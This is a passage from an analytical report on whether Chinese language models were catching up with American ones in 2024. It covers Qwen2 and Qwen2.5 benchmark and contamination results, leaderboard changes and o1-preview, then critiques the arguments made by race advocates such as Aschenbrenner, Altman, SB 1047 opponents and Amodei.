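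American companies were cutting prices as well. *Prices Tumble* calculates that OpenAI's price per token fell by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024. By August 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4o mini for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 10,000 summaries would have cost $8.70, about a dollar more than with DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek's remarkable price in May was therefore only a few months ahead of the American trend.

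It is unclear whether any American race advocate cited the price war in 2024. Americans who wrote about it used it to make other points. *Prices Tumble* treated the Chinese cuts as part of a worldwide fall in prices and a sign of a healthy industry. In November, ChinaTalk introduced DeepSeek to American readers as the company that had started the price war, and cited the price war as evidence that DeepSeek's research had made models much cheaper to run.

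## Qwen and the public rankings, June to October 2024

In June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2 took first place in a widely used ranking of open-weight models. In October Yi-Lightning, from the start-up 01.AI, passed the first version of GPT-4o in Chatbot Arena. Both results suggested that Chinese models were catching up, an argument two American publications had made over the summer. But neither put a Chinese model at the frontier, and in September OpenAI advanced the frontier with o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

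### From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the June models, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2024) describes their September successors. The compute figures below come from the usual rule of thumb.

| | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight sizes (billions of parameters) | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 57, 72 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 |
| Training text, largest model | 7 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
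| Training compute, largest model | about 3.0 × 10^24 | about 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Example answers for later training | over 500,000 | over 1 million |
| Longest reply | about 2,000 tokens | about 8,000 tokens |

The main change from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 was the amount of training text. For Qwen2, Alibaba's researchers had loosened their quality filter to get 12 trillion tokens, but the resulting model was not significantly better, so they stayed with 7 trillion. For Qwen2.5, they used Qwen2 to filter the training text. They also cut back on repetitive material from online shops and social media, and added text generated by Qwen2 models, much of it on mathematics and programming.

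Qwen also borrowed from DeepSeek. The 57-billion-parameter Qwen2 model is a mixture of experts with many small experts, as in DeepSeek's design, and uses 14 billion parameters for each token. Qwen2.5's final training used a method DeepSeek had published earlier that year. The model writes eight answers to a question, a second model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

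Alibaba published five of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows commercial use. The 3-billion-parameter model had a research license, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, had Alibaba's own Qwen license. The company kept two other models closed and sold access to them. One of these, Qwen2.5-Plus, was slightly better than Alibaba's best open-weight model, the 72-billion-parameter one, beating it on nine of 13 tests.

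Training Qwen2.5-72B took a little over a third of GPT-4's estimated compute. A cluster of 10,000 A100s running at 40% of rated speed, as assumed earlier, could have done it in about ten weeks.

### Scores against Llama

These are Qwen's own figures for the chat versions, in percent.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.2 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
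| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.9 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 49.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.3 | 77.6 | 86.0 | 84.1 |

Qwen2 beat Llama 3 70B on 14 of the 15 tests that Yang and colleagues report, though often by a fraction of a point. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July. Qwen2.5-72B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters, beat it on seven of 13 tests. The two models were about equal overall. Qwen was better at mathematics, and Llama was better at answering science questions and following instructions.

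The version of Qwen2.5-72B without chat training scored 86.1% on the original MMLU, almost the same as GPT-4. In June, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had still trailed on general knowledge. Qwen's result came 18 months after GPT-4's release, so a forecast that China would need two years to match GPT-4 was now wrong on general knowledge too.

The mathematics scores deserve some suspicion. Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.5% on MATH, higher than Llama 3.1 405B, a model over 50 times its size. Qwen had trained heavily on mathematics, which may fully explain the result, but test questions leaked into the training data would produce the same pattern.

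Yang and colleagues checked Qwen2 for leaks by looking for any run of 13 tokens that appeared both in a test question and in the training data. They found overlaps in 75% of HumanEval, 32% of MATH and 11% of MMLU, and attributed most of them to common code and formulas. When they dropped the overlapping questions, Qwen2's MATH score rose from 69.0% to 74.6%; it should have fallen if the model had memorized the answers. This suggests that copied questions did not inflate the score, but the method cannot detect reworded ones. The check also did not cover the mathematics text that Alibaba added for Qwen2.5.

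### Private tests against GPT-4o and Claude

Qwen also wrote its own tests and kept them private, which made the questions less likely to leak. In English, Qwen2-72B averaged 72.9 on these tests, behind GPT-4o at 76.1 and Llama 3 70B at 74.1. Llama led by four points in coding, although Qwen2 had scored higher on HumanEval. A company has little reason to invent results that put its own model behind a rival's, so these are probably better evidence than the public scores. Yang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2 had been trained on too little English text.

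In Chinese, Qwen2 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, 69.6 to 68.9, because it did better on factual questions and exam questions. It scored ten points lower in coding.

Qwen published the equivalent results for Qwen2.5 in December. It compared the model's English scores with those of OpenAI's August version of GPT-4o and Anthropic's October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Private English test | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
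|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Knowledge | 66.1 | 68.1 | 74.6 |
| Comprehension | 74.4 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Coding | 60.4 | 58.1 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 59.7 | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| Reasoning | 65.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Qwen2.5-72B averages 68.2 across all six categories, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 67.5 and behind Claude at 70.6. Without mathematics, it is slightly behind GPT-4o and five points behind Claude. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also beat both American models in mathematics, so this test probably suits the way Qwen trains its models. Even in Chinese, Claude led in four of the six categories, including a nine-point lead in coding.

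These reports sometimes describe Qwen more favorably than their results support. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes the 72-billion-parameter model as at least equal to Llama 3.1 405B in everything except following instructions, but Llama scored about a point higher in English knowledge and comprehension and four points higher in Chinese coding. For Qwen2, Yang and colleagues had people grade answers in ten languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Qwen2 averaged 3.93, GPT-4o 4.09 and Claude 3 Opus 4.15. The text calls Qwen2 competitive with most closed models, while the table's caption says it still has some way to go. Each language had only one grader, so the differences are rough.

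### Hugging Face changes its tests

By June 2024, Hugging Face had been running the Open LLM Leaderboard for about a year, giving every model the same questions in the same order. Arvan points out in *Technical review of the latest changes in the OpenLLM leaderboard* that anyone could check its scores by rerunning the tests, which is not possible for most figures in marketing material. On 11 June, Alibaba (2024) announced that Qwen2 was in first place.

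About two weeks later, Hugging Face replaced all the tests. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the old ones had become too easy and contained errors, and that some models seemed to have trained on the questions. The new set included the hardest part of MATH, murder mysteries about a thousand words long, MMLU-Pro, and GPQA, whose makers restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks.

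The new ranking adjusts for guessing:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing gets 10%, and a raw score of 55% counts as 50. The final score is the average over six tests.

*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved as many as 59 places when the tests changed. Qwen2-72B stayed first, with 43.02 points to 36.67 for Llama 3 70B. It would probably have fallen if its earlier rank had come from memorized questions. Five of the top ten models were Chinese, three from Qwen and two from 01.AI.

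The size of Qwen2's lead is less certain than the lead itself. Llama's chat version got an adjusted score of 4.92 on GPQA, compared with 19.67 for the version without chat training. If the chat version had matched that, Qwen2's lead would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 3.9. A score of 4.92 means about 29% correct on a test where guessing gets 25%, but Qwen's own report gives the same Llama model 41.9%. The two groups of testers must have posed the questions differently, which changed the score by more than these two models usually differ. Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B* shows the two models tied on a subset of GPQA, and Epoch's later index puts Qwen2 one point above Llama and level with the original GPT-4.

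### Yi-Lightning and the voters

Chatbot Arena's voters rated Qwen2 lower. Two days after its release, Willison (2024) noted in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* that it ranked 15th, while Llama 3 70B ranked 11th. This is consistent with Qwen's private English tests, where Llama was also ahead, since most of the site's conversations were in English. The Hugging Face ranking measured accuracy on difficult questions, which are a small part of what visitors ask on a chat site.

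Qwen2.5 scored 81.2 on Arena-Hard, a test that uses a language model as the judge instead of people. Despite the similar name, this is not a Chatbot Arena result.

01.AI did better with voters. Its closed model Yi-Large came out in May, and by July the company was near the top of the ranking, according to Tobin and Metz's *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*. Yi-Lightning followed on 16 October. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) ranks it sixth overall, and between second and fourth for Chinese, mathematics, coding and difficult requests. It had 1,287 points, the same as a version of Grok-2 from the American company xAI, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Yi (01.AI)*.

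Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, said at the launch that the best Chinese and American models were only five months apart (TMTPost, *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart*, 2024). The figure matches the time from 13 May, when OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that Yi-Lightning had just passed, to 16 October. Epoch AI's method would give a shorter lag on the same ranking, because the first American model to score higher than Yi-Lightning must have come out after GPT-4o. Both figures reflect only voters' preferences.

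Yi-Lightning had also passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is weaker evidence than passing GPT-4o, because voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers had counted against Claude. A model's rank also doesn't show the margin, which may be only noise. Chinese companies weren't the only ones with a reason to aim for high rankings. Reiter (2025) complains that OpenAI and other large developers adjust even well-designed tests in ways that raise their own scores.

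Together, the rankings are good evidence that Qwen2 and Yi-Lightning were strong models, but they don't reliably show small differences between those models and their American rivals. They also didn't show that a company could keep up with its rivals. At the launch, Lee denied rumors that Chinese start-ups were giving up on training large models from scratch, and said 01.AI never would. In mid-December, the media reported that 01.AI had disbanded its teams for training such models, and that Alibaba had offered their members jobs.

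### First among open-weight models

The most dramatic American report of Qwen2's victory was Tom's Hardware's *Chinese LLMs storm Hugging Face's chatbot benchmark leaderboard*, which quoted a post announcing that "Qwen 72B is the king". Hugging Face had to run the models itself, so the leaderboard covered only open models and did not include GPT-4o or Claude.

Because the best American models were closed, a Chinese company mainly had to beat Meta to be first among open-weight models. When Willison looked at Chatbot Arena in June, Llama 3 70B was the highest open-weight model at 11th, behind ten closed models. Even OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-4o mini, released six weeks after Qwen2, got 53% on the hardest MATH questions in Epoch AI's records, compared with 39% for Qwen2-72B.

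A country could thus lead in open-weight models while being a year behind at the frontier. The lead still mattered to developers who wanted a model they could run and modify themselves, but a race advocate concerned with who would build AGI first needed to look at how open models compared with closed ones.

### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the o1 models as trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before replying. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, and the process strengthens the lines of reasoning that lead to good results.

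Earlier models could also work step by step when asked, but they often chose an approach early and kept to it even after a mistake. A model trained like o1 is better at noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer chain of thought uses more computation per question. Developers could now improve answers by using more computation on each one, as well as by training a larger model on more text.

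The effect on difficult problems was large. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases o1 preview* reports that on AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o scored 13%, o1-preview 56.7% and the full o1 83%. Those scores are based on the most common answer among 64 attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, o1 scored 74%, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had been level with the best American models on this exam in June, but three months later it was far behind.

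OpenAI had made only o1-preview available to the public, so that model marked the new frontier. Nobody outside the company could yet use o1, which scored higher. In programming contests on the site Codeforces, o1-preview ranked above 62% of human competitors and o1 above 89%.

The improvement was mostly in mathematics, science and programming. A company that wanted a chatbot for customer service might have found Qwen2.5 or Yi-Lightning just as useful as before. But when Lee gave his figure of five months, he was measuring against a GPT-4o from May, and o1-preview had already been out for a month. Nobody could yet say how far behind o1-preview China was, because no Chinese company released a comparable model until November.

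Longer reasoning also shifted some demand for chips from training to inference. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20, which suited inference, so the chip controls hindered this way of improving answers less than they did the training of larger models.

### The case made to American readers

Tobin and Metz's article appeared in the *New York Times* in July, before o1-preview, and reported that several Chinese companies had recently produced systems that rivaled the leading American ones. Its evidence was:

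- Qwen2's first place among open-weight models
- 01.AI's place near the top of the general ranking
- Kling, a video generator that the Chinese company Kuaishou had released worldwide

OpenAI had demonstrated its video generator, Sora, but had not released it. Kling therefore made a Chinese company the first to release such a tool to the public, but that did not show its technology was better.

The same newspaper had used 01.AI in February as an example of Chinese dependence on Meta's technology. Tobin and Metz recalled that episode, but also described how a Stanford University team had presented a model that spring that turned out to be based on a Chinese one. This is fair evidence that borrowing went both ways. They quoted Lee as saying that 01.AI had disproved the belief that China lacked the talent or technology to compete, though as the company's founder he had an interest in saying so.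 The article gave no estimate of the lag.

It did include a dissenting view from Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, who said that Chinese companies were good at reproducing and improving on American work but "not as good at inventing something completely new". OpenAI's o1-preview, released two months later, was a good example of an American company doing something new. DeepSeek's latent attention was a smaller example of a Chinese company doing so.

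In August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a longer study by Hodan Omaar, *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024). The study concludes that it is probably only a matter of time before China catches up. For language models, the study relies mainly on SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese.

| SuperCLUE score | April 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
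| Best American model | 79 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 81 (GPT-4o) |
| Best Chinese model | 73 (Baichuan3) | 77 (Qwen2-72B) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 77 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 | 64 |

The gap between the top American model and the best Chinese one narrowed from six points to four. The best Chinese score rose four points, which probably understates the improvement, because several models that had not changed lost two or three points, suggesting that the June questions were harder. Against the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, the best Chinese model went from four points behind to two ahead. However, these results cover only two months, in the language where Chinese models have the greatest advantage, and an American model was first both times.

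The rest of ITIF's data was mixed. China published slightly more generative AI papers than the United States in 2023, about 12,450 to 12,030, but had only one of the ten most-cited institutions, while the United States had five. Over ten years, investors had put about $605 billion into American AI companies and $86 billion into Chinese ones. Of 20 Chinese language models in one study, 17 had used Nvidia chips. The share of the world's most elite AI researchers who came from China had risen from 10% to 26% between 2019 and 2022, nearly equal to the American 28%. These figures support the claim that China was gaining, but they can't show when it would catch up.

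ITIF also went beyond its evidence in its summary of the chip controls. It said the controls had limited success and had spurred China to develop its own technology, but the experts it interviewed disagreed, and some thought the controls were hurting Chinese developers in the short term. ITIF recommended more money for American research and faster adoption of AI.

ITIF's press release, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), went further, with Omaar saying that China was producing models "that exceed those of its global peers". The study itself said that American models performed better at the time, and quoted Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up ModelBest, as calling the gap with GPT-4 and similar models "significant".

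An article in the journal China Leadership Monitor argues against judging the contest by who invents things first. It contends that China's prospects depend more on how widely AI spreads through its economy, which neither model rankings nor counts of papers measure.

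## What race advocates said about China's position, June to October 2024

While Qwen and 01.AI were climbing the public rankings, a former OpenAI researcher, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors fighting a California safety bill all argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI. Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt had each given a figure for the American lead. These later advocates focused more on whether China could overtake the United States than on how far behind it was, and they said little about Chinese models.

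### Where Aschenbrenner thought China stood

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, made the fullest case. According to Lawfare, his book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, dates from 4 June 2024, and he was raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and expected superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, to follow. He argued that a country with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might have the kind of military advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

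His view of Chinese AI in 2024 was unflattering. The China chapter of *Situational Awareness* rates Chinese language models as "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs", and gives this evidence:

- Yi-Large, from 01.AI, ranked alongside GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, but more than a year after GPT-4's release.
- The earlier Yi-34B had almost the same architecture as Llama 2.
- Qwen's published code often credited the French company Mistral.
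- China published more AI papers than the United States but didn't seem to have made any of the key recent breakthroughs.

Only the first of these points measures a lag. Yi-Large came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, and Chinese developers' own test results that month implied about the same lag. The points about code are weaker, because 01.AI had trained Yi-34B's parameters from scratch and most language models share much of their architecture.

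Aschenbrenner didn't mention DeepSeek in his chapters on China and on security, although DeepSeek-V2 had been out for four weeks when he published. He did link to a January 2024 DeepSeek post in another chapter, apparently as evidence that mixture-of-experts designs save compute. He seems to have counted a Chinese lab's work as part of global progress in algorithms without considering what it implied about China.

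V2 would have been relevant by his own method. He estimated progress in algorithms partly from how far prices had fallen for a given level of ability. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 54.9% on MATH, the competition mathematics test, at one eighty-fifth of GPT-4's original input price. V2's base model scored 43.6%, just above the 42.5% he gave for pre-release GPT-4, and DeepSeek charged less than one two-hundredth of GPT-4's original price. V2 was strong in mathematics but trailed GPT-4 by eight points on general exam questions, and price is an imperfect guide to cost. Still, the comparison suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory was close to the Americans in efficiency.

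### His forecast: chips, power and stolen secrets

Aschenbrenner thought China would become a serious competitor once its government recognized the importance of AGI, which he believed it had not yet done. He compared dismissing China in 2024 to dismissing Google in late 2022, when OpenAI seemed far ahead. A year and a half later, Google was competing hard. He expected China to catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms.

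To build more, China would first need chips. Chinese factories could already make chips with a 7-nanometer process, the generation Nvidia had used for the A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that a Huawei Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and had performance close to an A100's. He assumed that Nvidia's H100 was three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000. By those figures, the same computing power cost 2 to 2.5 times as much from Huawei as from Nvidia.

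He considered this affordable because making the chips accounts for only a small part of a data center's cost. He estimated that making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the selling price, and that chips are 50% to 60% of a data center's cost. Even if manufacturing cost three times as much, the data center would cost at most about a quarter more.

This reasonably answers the objection that Chinese chips would be too expensive, but it doesn't show that China could make enough of them. Aschenbrenner called the quantity "a critical open question" and thought there was a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. He also noted that Huawei still depended on Western high-bandwidth memory and wondered why the United States allowed that memory to be exported. The December 2024 rule restricted those exports six months later.

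His second reason was electricity. He expected companies to plan a trillion-dollar cluster by the end of the decade that would draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of what the United States generated. American generation had barely grown in ten years, while China had added roughly as much capacity as the United States had in total. He therefore thought China could plausibly build the largest clusters first.

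But he didn't think the United States was bound to lose on power. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells could supply 100 gigawatts, that forty rigs could drill them in ten months, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He saw permits, environmental reviews and companies' climate commitments as the obstacles. His forecast that China would lead in electricity therefore depended on American policy staying the same. It also depended on his forecast about chips being right, since extra electricity is of little use without enough chips.

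Aschenbrenner considered theft the most likely way for China to stay competitive. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default, with better algorithms worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He estimated that improvements in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, the American advantage equals two to four years of progress. By comparison, he thought chip controls perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

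Aschenbrenner also predicted that the laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026. His evidence of poor security was fairly strong. American prosecutors had charged a Google employee with stealing AI code by pasting it into a notes application and converting the notes to PDF files. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of model parameters at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, but Andreessen only assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night.

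Some people doubted that stolen ideas would be enough, because training a large model also takes practical skill that nobody writes down. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese companies already had that skill, as their large models showed, and that someone could explain the missing ideas in an hour-long call. His reply is persuasive about China's engineers, but it makes his case for better security depend more on his low opinion of Chinese research. If Chinese researchers could find the ideas themselves, better security would delay China less than he hoped.

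### Open models and the end of published recipes

Aschenbrenner also predicted that open-weight models would fall behind. He argued that they were good in 2024 because companies had until recently published their methods, so a newcomer with enough money could copy them. But leading laboratories had stopped publishing and were running out of internet text to train on. He expected the next advances to come from secret work on reinforcement learning and on text generated by models. He therefore expected that "open source will have a much harder time competing", and that a few American laboratories would pull well ahead of everyone else.

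This was a forecast about China too, because most of the best Chinese models were open-weight. OpenAI's o1-preview soon gave it some support, since OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to open a large gap in mathematics and did not publish the details of its training. But Chinese companies were also developing training methods. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method that year, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5. In 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, a commentator for Brookings said the gap was much smaller than people had thought.

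The prediction is hard to test by results alone, because it allows for China either falling years behind if the secrets were kept or catching up if they leaked. It does rule out Chinese laboratories catching up mainly through their own research, but checking that would require tracing where their methods came from.

### How much lead he thought America needed

Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to adopt the security practices of secretive hedge funds immediately. With government help, they would then add much stricter measures, including data centers cut off from the internet, security clearances for researchers and constant monitoring of staff. He also wanted the largest clusters built in the United States or close allies, easier permits for power plants, and cooperation between AI companies and the military.

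The case for security holds as long as American laboratories know something valuable that Chinese ones do not, whatever the exact size of the lead. Aschenbrenner accepted that security might slow research by 10%, because he thought an advantage that grew more slowly was better than losing it altogether. Even Hanania, in a critical reply, thought some of the suggested improvements looked like easy gains.

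Aschenbrenner thought the size of the lead mattered more for safety, because the United States might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems. A two-year lead would leave room for that, but with a two-month lead he expected the country to race on. He considered a treaty unrealistic while either side could still hope to win. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules.

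This gives race advocates a reason to favor caution as well as speed, but he did not show that America had the lead it requires. His only dated comparison put China 14 months behind. A six-month pause would have used up almost half of that, and he predicted that theft would soon eliminate the rest.

### Altman on a lead that could disappear

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the *Washington Post* on 25 July that the United States was ahead in AI but that "continued leadership is far from guaranteed", as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). He warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous amounts to catch up with the United States and eventually overtake it. According to Ma, he also noted that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had said the winner would rule the world.

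The national plan was evidence of China's ambition but not of how good its models were, and it was already seven years old. Russia was not a serious competitor in AI models in 2024, so Putin's remark showed only that governments cared about the outcome.

Altman proposed four policies. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quotes him at more length:

- Companies and the government should protect model parameters and training data from hackers.
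- They should build far more data centers and power plants.
- The government should clarify its rules on exports and foreign investment in AI.
- An American-led coalition should help set global rules, perhaps through a body like the one that coordinates internet addresses.

The first three would be much the same whether China was six months or three years behind. The fourth depends more on how far behind China was. The United States set up the internet body in 1998, when it dominated the internet, and a country with good AI of its own would have less reason to accept American rules.

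OpenAI also stood to benefit from more data centers and power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is a reason to want evidence for Altman's later warnings, although it doesn't make them false.

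### The China argument against SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, used China to argue against regulation. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety plans, guard the models against theft, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

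The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against SB 1047, California's AI regulation bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA, predicted in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill would undermine American leadership. Fortune (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that SB 1047 was a "light touch, basic safety bill", and The Nation (2024) accused some of the bill's opponents of blatantly misleading the public.

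Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, signed by its chief legal officer, that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models". It concluded that this was the worst time to burden American companies. Its only source for the claim that Chinese companies were catching up was the *New York Times* article by Tobin and Metz from the previous week. For language models, that article relied on the rankings of Qwen2 and a 01.AI model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI built off open-source code matches American tech* identifies the 01.AI model as Yi-Large.

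Aschenbrenner had used the same model, Yi-Large, to argue that China was in the second tier. Both his description and Andreessen Horowitz's more alarming one are defensible. Yi-Large reached GPT-4's level 14 months late, but it was also close to the newest American models in users' votes, because votes didn't separate the top models by much.

But the firm's letter also contains evidence that American companies were ahead in training compute. To argue that the bill would soon cover too many companies, the firm cited Epoch AI's data and named three models above one of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, although Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is below the threshold. All three are American. Qwen2-72B, the best Chinese open-weight model at the time, had used about a tenth of the threshold amount.

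It is also unclear how a California law would move the lead to China. The firm argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state, citing technology companies that had moved or expanded to Texas and North Carolina. Similar moves by AI companies would hurt California but not the United States. The firm mentioned China as another possible destination, but an American laboratory that moved there would have had trouble getting chips.

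The bill would have let China take the lead only if it slowed American companies enough to use up their whole lead. If that lead was 14 months, and the bill made American progress 10% slower while China kept up the old American pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and last almost 12 years. At the same rate, a two-month lead would last 20 months. The argument made by the bill's opponents therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead, which they did not estimate.

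Safety rules would probably slow American companies by less than 10%. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the rules would shorten the American lead by a few days, and says the effect is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Chinese companies might slow down too, if Zhao Hejuan was right that they depended on following American releases.

Opponents had a better argument about open-weight models, where the American lead was weeks at most. If the bill had discouraged Meta from publishing its models, developers around the world might soon have turned to Qwen. Andreessen Horowitz did argue that the bill put open models at a disadvantage, but in a separate part of the letter, one mainly about competition and transparency. Even then, China would have gained in open models, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would still have been ahead of both Meta's and Qwen.

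OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on 21 August with a different argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China", and that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He gave no estimate of the advantage and cited no Chinese model. His argument was about which government should regulate AI, so it would have been equally strong or weak whatever the gap between the two countries. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company had not criticized any provision of the bill.

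Fear of foreign rivals could also be a reason to support SB 1047. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, who welcomed the bill because it would make developers protect their models from theft by adversaries. Such theft was Aschenbrenner's main concern. Andreessen also thought the laboratories were highly vulnerable to Chinese spies, but his firm listed the bill's cybersecurity requirements among the burdens it objected to.

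### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote mostly about the benefits of AI in "Machines of Loving Grace", a 15,000-word essay published in October 2024. But he also set out a plan for dealing with authoritarian countries, which he called an "entente strategy" and credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. As the Transformer article *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* outlines it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. The allies would then offer those rivals a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Rivals that refused would face a military with much better AI.

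The plan assumes that the democracies can get clearly ahead. Chip restrictions were supposed to create that lead as well as protect it, so the gap in 2024 matters less than the future gap, which has to be large. If China could match each American model within a year using its own technology, access to American AI would be worth about a year's head start, which is a small reward for changing a system of government. A strong open-weight model would reduce the reward further. For the military threat to work, the lead also has to last long enough for the democracies to turn better models into better weapons.

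The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy was "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests, whatever one's political preferences. He noted that others privately called it "crush China." Anthropic later said that the lead had not opened up as hoped and that Chinese laboratories had "remained close" by getting around export controls and by distillation. It added that new policies might still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

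### Four kinds of claim

Claims about China's position in 2024 fall into four kinds.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Years behind | Raimondo and Schmidt, by May | A figure of two or three years, without a calculation |
| Close behind | Andreessen Horowitz | The *New York Times* on Yi-Large and Qwen2 |
| Behind but able to overtake | Aschenbrenner | Yi-Large's ranking, borrowed code, and forecasts about chips, power and theft |
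| Behind but able to overtake | Altman | China's plan for 2030 and expected spending |
| No estimate | OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 | A lead to protect |
| No estimate | Amodei | A lead for the coalition to create |

Andreessen Horowitz's claim that China was "rapidly catching up" fits its row imperfectly, because a country can be catching up rapidly and still be well behind. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead only if they kept their secrets, so that claim belongs with his forecasts.

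Aschenbrenner and Andreessen Horowitz both relied on Yi-Large, a closed model, as evidence about China. Neither used DeepSeek-V2, whose design and training compute were public. Aschenbrenner's essay mentioned Qwen as an example of borrowed code, and Andreessen Horowitz cited it only through a newspaper.

Two other well-known advocates made the statements cited here outside 2024. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war" on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1.

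### Direction and stakes

The advocates' best reply is that, regardless of the gap in 2024, the United States had to prepare before anyone could know how close the race would be. Power plants take years to build, and Aschenbrenner thought that protecting models from a determined government would also take years. If AGI might arrive in 2027, work on both had to start in 2024. And if the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, even a small chance of losing would justify a large expense.

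This is a good reason to invest in security and electricity on uncertain evidence, because both take a long time and would be useful even if China turned out to be far behind. It is a weaker argument against SB 1047. If high stakes justified rejecting any rule that slowed American companies at all, they would also have justified rejecting Aschenbrenner's security measures, which he thought might slow research by 10%. High stakes make it more important to weigh how much a rule would slow companies against its benefit, and the advocates still needed an estimate of the lead to do that.

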